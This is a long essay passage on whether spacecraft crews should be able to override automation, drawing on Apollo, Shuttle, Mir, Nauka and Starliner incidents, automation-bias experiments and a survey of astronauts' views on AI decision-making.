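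The Dragon precedent is also weaker because a capsule near the station can usually back away and try again, while a lander close to the Moon's surface has to land or climb back to orbit before its fuel runs out. A crew in low Earth orbit can come home within hours, but the OIG says NASA would have no way to rescue a crew stranded on the Moon. A mistake that would spoil a docking could therefore be fatal during a landing. That is a reason to have a backup, but it also makes using one wrongly more dangerous.

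Under Bayt's document, the head of NASA's exploration directorate must endorse any waiver for a deep-space craft and accept the risk. The agency's chief of safety, chief engineer and chief health officer must also agree, as must the director of Johnson Space Center, where the astronauts are based. NASA could still approve a fully automatic landing through this process, but the officials who did so would have to sign the waiver. That partly answers who is to blame when no human approves the computer's individual decisions.

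The auditors recommended that NASA review the Crew Dragon waiver for lessons that apply to the landers, and NASA agreed. The review could help either side. If NASA found that it had granted the waiver mainly because of the automation's record on cargo flights, SpaceX would need a substitute for that experience. If the capsule's design had mattered more, Starship might qualify on similar grounds.

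On 18 May 2026, ten weeks after the audit, NASA OIG reported that NASA and SpaceX still disagreed about whether Starship met the manual control requirement.

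## What has happened in flight

The six Apollo landings are the only crewed Moon landings, and so the nearest precedent for the landing that NASA and SpaceX disagree about. According to Mindell's *Digital Apollo*, a history of pilots and computers in the programme, the commander took over from the computer in all six and landed with his hand on the stick. But the commanders still steered through the computer, and they took over whether or not anything had gone wrong, so the landings are not clear evidence that pilots do better than computers.

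### How manual the Apollo landings were

Ragsdale, in *Apollo Lunar Landing GN&C Lessons Learned*, describes the programs that flew the lander. (GN&C stands for guidance, navigation and control.) One program, P63, braked the craft from orbital speed, and a second, P64, guided it to a point about 30 metres above the target. During P64 the commander could move the target by tilting his joystick. For the touchdown he had three programs to choose from:

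- **P65** was fully automatic. It cancelled all horizontal motion and lowered the craft at about 1 metre per second.
- **P66** let the commander tilt the craft, which moved it forward or sideways, while the computer ran the engine. Each click of a switch changed the rate of descent by 1 foot (30 centimetres) per second.
- **P67** gave him the throttle as well.

Every landing used P66. NASA gave up on P67 before Apollo 11 because simulations showed that it overloaded the pilot. Programmers eventually deleted both P65 and P67 to make room for other changes.

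Even in P66, the commander did not work the thrusters directly. According to a National Space Society review of Mindell's book, he used a stick and a switch to tell the computer what tilt and vertical speed he wanted, and the computer maintained them. P66 would probably meet the minimum in NASA's current rule on manual control, since the commander was bypassing guidance. A ban on computers between the pilot and the engines would have ruled out every Apollo landing.

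In Ragsdale's account of Apollo 11, the program alarms and Neil Armstrong's takeover from the automatic mode had different causes. In the usual story, which Mindell begins with, Armstrong switched off the automatic mode in response to a program alarm.

The alarms came from an overloaded computer. Eyles (2004), in *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer*, traces them to a faulty interface with a radar that the crew did not need for landing. The fault took about 13% of the computer's time and set off five alarms, each with a software restart. Ragsdale says the alarms distracted the crew but did not affect the automatic guidance, so the computer recovered by itself. The crew still had reason to be wary. In a guide to the landing software, Eyles warns astronauts that frequent alarms can precede worse behaviour, such as swings in the craft's attitude, and notes that Apollo 11 had three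 within 40 seconds.

Armstrong took over because the lander, at about 300 metres, was approaching a steep crater surrounded by boulders the size of cars. It was about 4 miles (6 kilometres) off course. Ragsdale attributes the error mainly to thrusters that Armstrong had fired after undocking, to test the controls and look at landmarks. Each firing changed the craft's speed slightly, but the program that tracked such changes was not yet running. Armstrong pitched the craft forward at about 210 metres to fly across the crater, and selected P66 at about 120 metres. When he touched down, he was 20 seconds from a mandatory abort for lack of fuel.

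Ragsdale thinks the craft probably would have crashed if Armstrong had left the landing to P65. The computer could measure its height and speed, but it could not detect boulders. Armstrong could also have used P64 to move the target while the computer kept flying. The landing therefore shows that somebody had to choose a different spot, but not that somebody had to steer.

Pilots usually switched to P66 at about 150 metres as a matter of course, so the other five landings should not be counted as rescues. On Apollo 12, the navigation was so accurate that the commander seemed surprised to find his target directly ahead, but he still landed in P66 and almost backed into a crater. Ragsdale also points out that many of Apollo's problems came from computer limits that no longer exist. A lander that can map the ground with lasers might have avoided Armstrong's crater without his help, so Apollo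 11 is better evidence for overruling a computer that can't map the ground than for overruling one that can.

Apollo also shows the value of a backup that differs from the main system. The lander carried a second, simpler computer, programmed by a different contractor so that the two would not share a mistake. It could guide the craft back to orbit but could not land it. On Apollo 13 it controlled most of the journey home, including two course corrections, because the main computer needed more electricity and cooling water than the crew could spare.

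### Two takeovers on the Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle could also land itself, but in 135 flights no crew let it complete a landing. Ragsdale's memo describes two early flights on which the commander took over from the computer, with opposite results.

On the Space Shuttle's first flight, in 1981, NASA planned to leave re-entry to the computer until the craft had slowed below the speed of sound. At about 20 times that speed, as the Shuttle banked from one side to the other to control its path, its thrusters began swinging the nose left and right without settling. John Young, the commander, switched to manual control and stopped the oscillation. He also flew the remaining bank reversals by hand, returning control to the computer after each one.

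On the third flight, the computer flew the Shuttle until it was about 38 metres above the ground. When the commander took over, the craft went into a severe pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's corrections arrive out of step with the craft's motion and make it worse. The handover created this danger, since the automation had been working. On later flights the commander took over much earlier, while the craft was still lining up with the runway, and so had more time to get the feel of it.

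Young's override was also easier to undo than Armstrong's. An Apollo commander who had selected P66 could not go back to P65, so a mistaken takeover would have committed him to landing by hand. On the Shuttle, Young could have returned to automatic flight a few seconds later, so a mistaken override would have done less harm.

### The collision with Mir

On 25 June 1997, a cosmonaut steering a cargo ship by remote control crashed it into the Russian space station Mir. The collision caused the first loss of cabin pressure on an orbiting spacecraft, according to NASA's *Mir-Progress Collision*.

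Ships of this type, called Progress, normally docked by themselves, using a radar system called Kurs. Kurs came from Ukraine, and its price rose steeply after the Soviet Union broke up. Russian controllers wanted to know whether a cosmonaut aboard Mir could dock the ships instead using TORU, a backup system with two hand controllers and a television picture from the approaching ship. *Collision in Space*, a study of the human factors in the accident, reports that they had already tried this in March. The picture failed, and the ship missed the station by between 30 and 200 metres. The controllers suspected interference from the Kurs radar, so they switched it off for the second attempt.

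That left the commander, Vasili Tsibliyev, without a reading of distance or speed. He had to judge both from how fast the station grew on his screen, where it was hard to see against moving clouds. The ship, Progress M-34, was approaching at about 6.5 metres per second instead of the planned 5. His crewmates stood at the windows with handheld lasers to measure its distance, but they could not see it when they needed to. Tsibliyev realised the ship was coming too fast when it was about 250 metres away, roughly a minute before impact. He braked continuously, but the ship still struck the Spektr module at about 3 metres per second.

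Those figures give a rough idea of how late he was. If the braking was steady, the ship's average speed over the last 250 metres was 250 / 60, or about 4.2 metres per second, so it must have started at about 5.3 to end at 3. The deceleration was then (5.3 − 3) / 60, or about 0.039 metres per second squared, and the distance the ship needed to stop was:

stopping distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration) = 5.3² / (2 × 0.039) ≈ 360 metres

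Tsibliyev was therefore about 110 metres short, or about 20 seconds late. The calculation ignores his sideways thrust and the curve of the orbit, but it shows that he needed only a little more warning, which a working radar could have given him. In later simulations, many other manoeuvres avoided the collision, as did making none.

Calling this an error of human control is fair but incomplete. The people who planned the test had removed both the automation and the information a person would need to fly the approach without it. Tsibliyev had last trained on a TORU simulator four months earlier and had had two days of rest since. Controllers had told him to save fuel, which discouraged early braking, and his pay depended partly on completing the planned tasks. When other cosmonauts tried a similar approach in a simulator, some missed the docking target and some hit the station. The only one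 who braked successfully did so partly by ignoring the instructions. However, many of these simulations made the ship harder to handle than the real one.

Two other manual dockings at Mir that year succeeded. In February, the automatic approach of a Soyuz capsule went slightly out of line within metres of the station, and its commander, Tsibliyev, docked it by hand, according to *Resident Crews of the Mir* on Spacefacts, an unofficial catalogue of crewed flights. In August, Spacefacts reports, Mir's computer crashed just before another Progress arrived and the automatic docking system shut down, so Anatoli Solovyov completed the docking by remote control. In both cases the automation had already brought the ship close, whereas Tsibliyev had to fly M-34 in from 6 kilometres.

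### Eleven minutes to close a hatch

After the impact, the crew had about 28 minutes before low pressure would force them to abandon Mir. The flight engineer, Aleksandr Lazutkin, had seen the ship hit Spektr, so the crew did not have to search for the leak. They closed the hatch to Spektr after 11 minutes. A calculation from Mir's volume of 380 cubic metres and its fall in pressure suggests a hole about 2 centimetres across.

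A motorized hatch would not have saved the crew much time, because cables and tubes ran through the opening. NASA's *Collision and Recovery*, which draws on the crew's accounts, describes Lazutkin and the American astronaut Michael Foale pulling these apart one by one. They wasted about a minute trying to untie a hatch cover, gave up and fetched a thinner one, which the air pressure pushed into place. An automatic hatch would have jammed on the cables unless its designers had given it a way to cut them. After years of improvised repairs, a computer's model of a station can easily lack such details.

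Some of those cables had carried power from Spektr's solar panels. With them disconnected and the station tumbling, Mir lost power, its central computer shut down and the crew spent about a day and a half largely in the dark. Controllers in Moscow needed to know how fast the station was spinning to stop it, so Foale held his thumb up to the stars at a window, estimated how fast they were moving past and radioed the result. The controllers then fired the station's engines, and the correction was rough but worked. Later Foale used a scale model of Mir and a flashlight to work out which thruster pulses would turn the panels toward the Sun.

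Supporters of human control can reasonably cite this as improvisation that no procedure covered. But on 17 July an exhausted member of the same crew, Lazutkin, disconnected the wrong cable during a training exercise, and the station lost power and tumbled again. The crew also discovered that they could not switch on their escape capsule unless the station had power. A backup that depends on the system it replaces may fail along with it, and neither a better pilot nor a better computer would have helped here.

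A cargo ship with supplies docked automatically on 7 July, 12 days after the collision. Nobody tells stories about that docking.

### Nauka's thrusters

On 29 July 2021 a software fault had a similar effect on the International Space Station. Nauka, a new Russian laboratory module, had docked that morning. About three hours later its thrusters began to fire as two cosmonauts were preparing to open its hatch, according to *Russia's Nauka module briefly tilts space station with unplanned thruster fire* (2021). The station lost control of its orientation for 47 minutes. *Russia blames space station lab incident on software failure* (Litvinova, 2021) reports that this threatened the station's power supply and communications, which both depend on which way it points.

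Roscosmos blamed a software fault that had produced a direct command to fire the module's engines, EarthSky reports. Controllers had spent the flight to the station repairing other failures on Nauka. IEEE Spectrum's *Nauka's Troubled Flight* asks whether their hurried software changes helped cause the misfire. If they did, the misfire also resulted partly from a human error made days earlier.

The station's software responded before people did. Super Punch's *at 12:45 p.m. EDT (1645 GMT), thrusters on Nauka fired* (2021), a blog post that appears to reproduce a news report, describes how the station detected the turn and ordered the module Zvezda to fire in the opposite direction. A docked cargo ship finished the correction. The software worked as designed, but it only countered the turn while Nauka's thrusters kept firing. SpacePolicyOnline's *Russia Blames Software Error For Nauka Misfire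 That Changed ISS Attitude* (2021) quotes Zebulon Scoville, a NASA flight director on duty that day, who called the situation a "force fight" and said the station had brought "a knife to a gun fight".

People were slow to grasp how serious the firing was. The first warning reached Houston at 12:34 pm Eastern time, and Scoville initially thought it might be a mistake. According to NASA (2021), controllers noticed the firing at 12:45. The agency first estimated that the station had tilted 45 degrees, but it had turned 540 degrees, or one and a half rotations.

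NASA maintained that the crew had never been in danger, and ground teams regained control within the hour. The incident supports several positions, because automation both caused the fault and responded to it fastest, while the people in charge needed time to believe their screens. The kind of limit that would have kept HAL away from the airlocks would also have helped here. Nauka needed its engines to reach the station, but a cut-off that disabled them after docking would have prevented the misfire, whichever program was at fault.

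### Starliner's lost thrusters

Boeing's Starliner capsule carried its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the International Space Station in June 2024. As they approached, five of the thrusters that steer the capsule shut down. NASA later found that the thrusters had triggered the capsule's fault protection, software that takes failing equipment out of use (SpaceQ, 2026). It concluded that they probably had real defects, including propellant that turned partly to vapour and seals that swelled into the propellant's path, and that the guidance software had contributed by firing them so often.

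Automatically switching off a bad thruster is sensible, but switching off five left the capsule unable to fly forward or dock, and with less control over where its nose pointed. According to New Space Economy, a website that summarises the investigation, the crew flew by hand while ground controllers test-fired the thrusters one at a time and recovered four of the five. The software then completed the docking, and the capsule arrived well within its permitted error, as Wilmore recalls in Boeing's *CFT Commander Rates Starliner Handling of Manual Flying Tests* (2024).

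The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) quotes the investigators' conclusion that backing away for another attempt, or returning to Earth at once, could have made the thrusters worse and put the crew at greater risk. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said that controllers and crew had "appropriately challenged" the flight rules. The episode is stronger evidence for human judgement than Apollo 11, because the hard part was deciding whether the rules still made sense. A computer that followed those rules strictly might have chosen the more dangerous option, though one able to estimate the risk of each option might have made the same decision as the people.

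The crew could not have done this alone. Controllers decided in real time which thrusters to test and sent the commands. At Mars, the crew or the ship's software would have had to do that work.

Manual flying had been part of the test plan, and the investigators found that it did not cause the thruster failures. Wilmore liked how the capsule handled and told reporters in July 2024 that he had been tempted to give it a 1, the best score on the Cooper-Harper scale. Boeing's account of his remarks mentions the five thrusters but not the loss of control. In February 2026 NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, because of the loss of control and the financial damage. Human rating requires more than good handling, because a capsule that is a pleasure to fly can still be unsafe.

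Starliner returned without its crew in September 2024, under automatic control, and landed safely. During descent, a thruster on the crew module failed, leaving only one to control the same axis. The investigators concluded that losing that one too would have killed any crew aboard. Manual control would not have helped in that case, because neither a pilot nor a computer can steer without working thrusters.

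Managers had known about the thruster problems for years. Thrusters had failed on both earlier test flights, and NASA accepted the risk without resolving the cause. Witnesses said that people yelled in meetings during the weeks of debate over how to bring the astronauts home, and that some engineers felt unable to dissent. A comparison of a computer's judgement with a human's should include decisions made this way, as well as the skill two pilots showed near the station. People on the ground did eventually choose to send the capsule back empty, which proved a sound precaution. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* reports that the date of the capsule's next flight, also without a crew, is under review.

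### Flying Orion by hand

Astronauts have since flown a spacecraft by hand when nothing was wrong. About three hours into the Artemis II mission, on 1 April 2026, the crew steered their Orion capsule toward and away from the rocket stage they had just left. The manoeuvres lasted about 70 minutes, according to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Update* (2026). Astronomy's *Artemis Orion spacecraft passes docking demo with flying colors* reports that the pilot, Victor Glover, found the controls precise enough for very small movements. The computer then flew the capsule to a safe distance.

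Three days later Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen steered Orion for 41 minutes in two thruster modes, as Starlust's *Artemis II astronauts Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen complete manual piloting demo* (2026) reports. NASA cancelled a third session on 8 April to make room for a propulsion system test that required the capsule to hold steady.

Most of Orion's flying is automatic, including its large engine burns, so these sessions tested a backup. They showed that trained people could fly a healthy spacecraft close to a target at a time they chose. Nobody had to notice a fault, distrust the computer or take over in a hurry, as Young did on the Shuttle.

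They also gave crews practice, which is harder to get on a longer voyage. Tsibliyev had last trained four months before he lost control of the Progress, and a crew would usually take longer than that to reach Mars. A ship could carry a simulator. The crew could also fly some manoeuvres by hand, which would use some fuel and carry a small risk each time.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who or what erred | Who or what recovered | Time available |
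|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 11, alarms (1969) | Radar interface | The computer, by restarting | Three alarms in 40 seconds |
| Apollo 11, landing site (1969) | Navigation, after thruster firings it did not register | Commander, steering through the computer | 20 seconds left before a mandatory abort |
| First Shuttle re-entry (1981) | Automatic control | Commander | Part of one bank reversal |
| Third Shuttle landing (1982) | Late handover to the commander | Commander | Seconds |
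| Soyuz at Mir (February 1997) | Automatic approach | Commander | The last few metres |
| Progress M-34, approach (June 1997) | Ground planners and commander | Nobody | About a minute after he noticed |
| Progress M-34, leak (June 1997) | The same people | Crew | 28 minutes, of which they used 11 |
| Progress at Mir (August 1997) | Station computer | Commander, by remote control | Shortly before docking |
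| Nauka (2021) | Module's software | Station software and ground teams | Control lost for 47 minutes |
| Starliner, approach (2024) | Thrusters, and managers who accepted the risk | Ground teams and crew | About an hour of manual flight |

Good information seems to have mattered at least as much as time to act, though ten cases are too few to separate the two. Tsibliyev had a minute to act but only a poor television picture, and he failed. The crew that later sealed the leak knew exactly which module was losing air. Young could see and feel what his craft was doing, and he corrected an oscillation at 20 times the speed of sound.

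Counting the table's rows can't show whether crews or computers perform better, because the table overrepresents rescues and accidents. People retell rescues, and investigators write long reports about accidents, but little is written about an automatic docking that goes well. Progress ships visited Mir every one to three months, normally under automatic control. That amounts to dozens of dockings over the station's life, and the table includes only the ones that went wrong.

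Crew mistakes that do no harm also tend to go unrecorded. Suppose that in 1,000 automated approaches, crews save the ship from 8 computer errors but cause 12 close calls by stepping in when they should not have. If close calls are as serious as computer errors, the power to override has done more harm than good. But if historians hear about every rescue and only a third of the close calls, they will count 8 rescues and 4 mistakes, and the override will seem to have helped. These numbers are invented, but real ones would be hard to collect because a crew that takes over needlessly and then docks without damage has little reason to report it.

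No crew let Apollo's P65 or the Shuttle's automatic system complete a landing, so nobody knows how often either would have failed. The record therefore lacks the most useful comparison, between automatic and piloted landings of the same spacecraft. Pilots have also landed on the Moon only six times. Those six successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%, by the same formula that limits what a few flawless automatic flights can prove.

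All of these computers followed rules that people had fixed in advance. Apollo's guidance flew to the coordinates it had, and Starliner's fault protection switched off thrusters that met its test for failure. When they went wrong, the cause was bad data, a bad command or a situation that the rules did not fit, and a person who understood the rules could usually work out afterwards what had happened. No crew has yet flown with a computer in command that chooses by weighing options. Such a computer might have flagged a problem with Apollo 11's landing site or kept a weak thruster in use because the capsule needed it, but it might also have made the wrong choice for reasons that no one in Houston could reconstruct.

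## Experiments and a survey with crews

An experiment can show how a crew would have done with a different computer, which flight history can't. Researchers can present several groups with the same faults, vary how much the computer does for each group, and choose when it fails. The best-controlled experiments used students rather than astronauts. NASA has tested software with real crews, but under less controlled conditions.

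### A life-support system with a fallible assistant

AutoCAMS is a computer simulation of the life-support system in a remote space capsule. It regulates oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity by itself until something breaks. The participant then has to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected system by hand for the minute the repair takes. Meanwhile, to imitate the competing demands on a real operator, the participant must also record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears.

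In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students to handle nine possible faults and divided them into four groups of 14. One group worked unaided, and each of the others used a different version of an assistant program. The simplest version only diagnosed the fault. The second also listed the actions to take. The most automated version also carried out those actions if the student approved, which puts it at level 5 on the ten-level scale of automation.

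The students worked through five 40-minute blocks, each with at least six faults. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks. In the middle three, the three aided groups had the assistant, which correctly diagnosed 18 faults in a row and then got the 19th wrong. The experimenters had warned the students that the assistant was not perfect and told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

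While the assistant was right, aided students ordered the correct repair first time for nearly 100% of faults, compared with 91% for the unaided group. Students with the most automated version took 21 seconds on average to order the repair, against 28 for the other two versions, although all three gave the same diagnosis. They were quicker partly because they checked less. For the hardest faults, a proper check meant trying a control and watching the effect, which they tended to skip.

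When the assistant was wrong, 18 of the 42 aided students (43%) followed it. Thirteen of the 14 unaided students diagnosed the same fault correctly. The three versions of the assistant misled similar numbers of students, so leaving more of the response to the human did not protect against a wrong diagnosis.

The assistant was still worth having on average. Suppose it is wrong about a fraction q of faults, and that people catch 57% of its mistakes, as these students did. Then:

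share of faults diagnosed correctly = (1 − q) × 100% + q × 57%

This falls to the unaided group's 91% when q is about 0.21, so on these figures the assistant improves diagnosis as long as it is wrong about fewer than one fault in five. But the calculation treats all faults as equally serious, and the assistant would be less useful if the faults it misdiagnosed were also the most dangerous. The calculation also relies on a single wrong diagnosis per student, and people would probably check more carefully if the assistant were often wrong.

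The same numbers roughly measure two quantities in the override inequality. These students caught 57% of the computer's errors, fewer than the 70% in the earlier illustration, but they almost never rejected a correct diagnosis.

In the last block, the students worked without the assistant. Thanks to practice, those who had used either of the two less automated versions were better at keeping the oxygen level in range by hand than they had been in the first block. Those who had used the most automated version were slightly worse. Their ability to diagnose faults did not suffer, because all the students had kept checking diagnoses. The out-of-the-loop problem therefore affected only the skill they had stopped practicing because the computer did the task for them.

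The loss was small, but it followed just two hours of automation. Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects develop over months or years in real work, so they may be larger there than in the experiment.

### Looking without seeing

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Only the other seven fit the obvious explanation for automation bias, that people don't bother to check.

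The timing of the students' mouse clicks showed that those who caught the mistake spent longer than usual on each reading once the readings stopped matching the diagnosis. Those who missed it spent no longer than they had on earlier faults. They seemed to look at the readings without really checking them.

Manzey and colleagues tested this idea with 88 more students, who all used the most automated version. At the end of the session, the assistant gave a wrong diagnosis. As soon as a student accepted or rejected it, the simulation stopped and the student had to report what the readings had been. Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis. Six had not checked everything. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly recall what they had looked at. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the assistant's diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. Only one student knew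 that the readings contradicted the assistant, and he could give no clear reason for following it.

On a spacecraft, a log of opened displays would record those four people as having checked properly. A crew could therefore easily satisfy a rule requiring them to review the evidence before approving a plan without really reviewing it. The students in the first experiment had also spent the previous day learning the system, so unfamiliarity with it is an unlikely explanation.

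The second experiment also measured the effect of seeing the assistant fail. Half of the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Every student then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one at the end. The table shows how many students followed that final wrong diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses just before the final mistake | Assistant had never failed | Assistant had failed once |
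|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

One early failure made students much less likely to follow the next one. The length of the successful run made no reliable difference, although the groups were small and even the longer run lasted only about two hours.

After the early failure, the students' stated trust dropped sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Even as their trust returned, they kept opening 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% among students who had never seen the assistant fail. A crew's stated trust in the computer may therefore be a poor measure of how carefully they check it.

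### Whether more automation makes failure worse

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* is by Wickens, colleagues and Onnasch, who was also one of the AutoCAMS researchers. DOA stands for degree of automation, which rises when a computer takes over more stages of a task or leaves the human less say within a stage. The paper defends their finding, from a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, that more automation improves performance while it works but makes things worse when it fails. They call this trade-off the "lumberjack effect" because taller trees fall harder.

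Few of the 18 experiments reported effect sizes in a form that could be combined, so the researchers ranked the versions of automation within each experiment from least to most automated, ranked the results in the same way, and calculated how well the two rankings matched. A value of +1 means the measure always rose with the degree of automation, and −1 means it always fell.

| Measure | Experiments | Average rank correlation |
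|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

The evidence is strongest for the benefit in normal operation. The harm after a breakdown is less certain, since only five of the nine experiments found any. The fall in workload narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

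The trade-off looked much steeper in the six experiments that compared software that only analyses a situation with software that also selects an action. In these comparisons, the correlation was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for recovery. The recovery figure adds little independent support for leaving the choice of action to the crew, because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured recovery. One was the AutoCAMS experiment with 56 students, and members of the same Berlin group ran the other.

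Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments, but decision aids can mislead experienced pilots too. In a study that Manzey and colleagues describe, one aid told pilots whether ice was forming on the wing or the tail, and another also told them what to do about it. Pilots made better decisions with either aid when it was right. When it was wrong, they did worse than with no aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the advice. The aid that recommended an action did more harm than the one that only reported where ice was forming.

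Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, got a different result with licensed nuclear plant crews. They tested the crews in a full simulator of a power plant and varied how much of the work of carrying out procedures was done by software. The crews' awareness of the situation improved as the software did more, and the expected effects on workload and on handling failures did not appear.

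Wickens and colleagues replied that the failure in this experiment was a valve in the plant that did not close. The software never failed, and software that helps people manage faults ought to help when it is working. They also objected that operators' awareness was measured by asking them how important various readings were rather than what the readings showed. The operators reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

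The objection about what failed seems the most important, and it helps reconcile the two sets of results. The nuclear experiment resembles a ship whose cooling pump breaks while the computer works normally. AutoCAMS also covers cases where the computer is wrong about the pump. More automation could help a crew deal with the broken pump and still make them worse at catching the computer's mistake.

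The two sides also disagree about whether simple experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways. On that view, adding a few more tasks to AutoCAMS would not make it a good model of a spacecraft. Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody has settled whether the lumberjack effect holds in complex real work, but they think the nuclear experiment was too weak a test to rule it out. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, report that expert operators in another complex simulation showed some of the effects found in the laboratory.

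A later laboratory experiment supports only part of the lumberjack effect. In *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2022), participants tracked vessels around a simulated submarine. Some worked by hand, some received recommendations and some had software that acted for them. The last group stayed aware of the situation and kept their ability to work by hand, but they were less likely than those who received recommendations to notice the software's mistakes.

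These studies provide stronger evidence that people miss a computer's mistakes than that they lose the skill to take over from it. For a short flight, this suggests concentrating on how the crew check the computer. The evidence on skill comes from sessions of a few hours, so we can infer little from it about a voyage of several months.

### NASA's tests without help from the ground

NASA's experiments instead tested whether software could help a crew do work that mission control normally does. Frank describes a series of tests in the Deep Space Habitat, a mock-up of a spacecraft's living quarters, in which crews and flight controllers worked through ordinary activities, equipment failures and medical emergencies. The experimenters delayed messages between the crews and controllers by 1.2 to 5 seconds to simulate a mission to the Moon, 50 seconds for an asteroid near Earth and 300 seconds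 for Mars. The Mars figure is near the low end of the real range.

The teams tried each scenario at each delay in two ways. In one, they worked much as International Space Station teams do today. In the other, they had software for planning and fault management, extra information displays and new rules for communicating between crew and ground.

Longer delays generally increased the mental workload of both crews and controllers. The new tools reduced it for both groups and made their work easier to coordinate. Frank reports the direction of these changes but not their size. The software, displays and communication rules were introduced together, so the comparison does not show how much the software contributed. If most of the benefit came from the new rules, for example, NASA could get it without giving the computer more to do.

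Astronauts on the station tested similar tools for seven months. On 22 occasions they managed a device that analyses the purity of the drinking water and a set of crew laptops, both of which specialists on the ground normally look after. The software monitored 22 measurements from the water analyser and could detect 70 faults in it. It also planned up to six activities at a time, subject to ten constraints. For the laptops it monitored another 161 measurements. Astronauts could also consult equipment diagrams and data displays that they do not usually have.

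The astronauts and the software together successfully managed the water analyser 88% of the time. Frank gives no success rate for ground specialists doing the same work, and he does not separate the software's mistakes from the astronauts'. So the test showed that a crew could do the job with the software's help, but not whether they did it as well as mission control.

An 88% success rate is probably tolerable for a water test that someone can repeat, but it would be far too low for a series of actions that all had to go right. If each task succeeded independently at that rate, a crew would complete ten in a row only about 28% of the time.

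In both tests the software advised people who remained in charge, so neither was a trial of full autonomy. Unlike the AutoCAMS experimenters, Frank does not describe any attempt to make the software mislead the crew. The workload results support the case for advisory software, since a crew with less to do can give more attention to each decision.

All these people also worked in conditions they were used to. The AutoCAMS students sat at desks, and the station astronauts were already living in weightlessness. A crew who took over a lunar landing would do so after a change in gravity, which can disturb the sense of balance. Bollinger's team at NASA's Johnson Space Center is studying how spaceflight affects a crew's ability to take manual control in a simulated Moon landing, and whether any effect is linked to changes in balance and thinking. Anderson (2026), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence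 in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*, describes the study as still under way. If spaceflight makes people noticeably worse at the task, astronauts who pass a simulator test before launch may still be unready to take over at the Moon.

### What astronauts say they want

For her doctoral research at Colorado State University, Anderson surveyed people who might have to live with such a computer. In the summer of 2025 she invited 73 people in NASA's astronaut office and 50 in its office for analog astronauts, who take part in simulated missions on Earth. Of these 123, 27 people began the survey and 25 finished it. About 63% of those who began were analog astronauts, and about 30% had flown in space.

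No respondent chose fully autonomous AI as their preferred way of making decisions. About 59% chose collaboration between human and AI, and 52% chose human decisions with AI as a tool. These add up to more than 100%, so respondents could evidently choose more than one answer. Nearly everyone wanted a human override available at all times, whereas NASA's rules allow some exceptions.

Anderson also described four situations: running life support, doing routine checks, repairing a faulty carbon dioxide scrubber and dealing with a small hole in the hull. The most popular role for the AI was "Assistant", which executes commands under supervision, though preferences varied between situations. Respondents wanted the AI to be more reliable when the danger was greater. In one situation, 92% wanted it to be right at least 99% of the time.

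With an AI that only just met that standard, even a few mistaken overrides could outweigh the benefit of the errors a crew caught. If a mistaken override did as much harm as a missed error, then by the override inequality, a crew who caught 57% of the AI's errors, as the AutoCAMS students did, would do more harm than good if they wrongly overrode more than about six in 1,000 of its sound decisions.

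Most respondents accepted only minimal risk from AI failures in life support, navigation and emergencies, but more of them would accept moderate or severe risk in scientific experiments. This fits the practice of choosing a level of automation for each function. Most also said they "somewhat trust" AI in high-stakes environments, though their answers on full autonomy might suggest more hostility.

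The number of replies limits what the survey can show. Anderson gives a margin of error of ±17.6 percentage points, which comes from this formula:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n) × √((N − n) / (N − 1))

Here n is the 25 people who finished and N is the 123 she invited. The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, and the two values of 0.5 represent an assumed even split of opinion, which gives the widest margin. The last part narrows the margin because 25 people are a sizeable share of a population of 123.

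The formula for the margin of error assumes that respondents were chosen at random. But people chose whether to take part, as Anderson acknowledges, and those with strong opinions about AI may have been more willing to do so. The margin covers only random sampling error, not self-selection. Because it is calculated from the number of replies, it would be the same even if all 25 people had answered because they disliked AI.

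Participation in Anderson's survey seems to have been uneven. Analog astronauts were 41% of the people she invited but 63% of those who began the survey. If those labels match the two offices, about 34% of the analog astronauts responded but only about 14% of the astronaut office, so the people most likely to fly are underrepresented.

The finding that nobody wanted full autonomy has a similar limit. Even if the 27 respondents had been a random sample, the result would be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with as many as 11 of the 123 people favouring it. Because the sample was not random, the true number could be higher. The result is still good evidence that full autonomy is unpopular among the respondents, and it would be surprising if the others overwhelmingly favoured it.

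A larger survey would not settle whether an override makes a ship safer, because people can misjudge their own performance. Astronauts know a great deal about their work and what they would find intolerable, and a crew might distrust their ship if the agency ignored their views. But asking people whether they want to be able to step in does not measure how often they would notice that they should. All the AutoCAMS students could reject a diagnosis, yet 43% of those with an assistant in the first experiment failed to reject a wrong one.

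### Preparing a crew to use the override

The experiments suggest several ways to make an override more useful. The best supported is to let people see the computer fail before they have to rely on it. In the second AutoCAMS experiment, seeing a single wrong diagnosis cut students' later errors from 20% to 5%. A verbal warning was not enough, since every student had received one.

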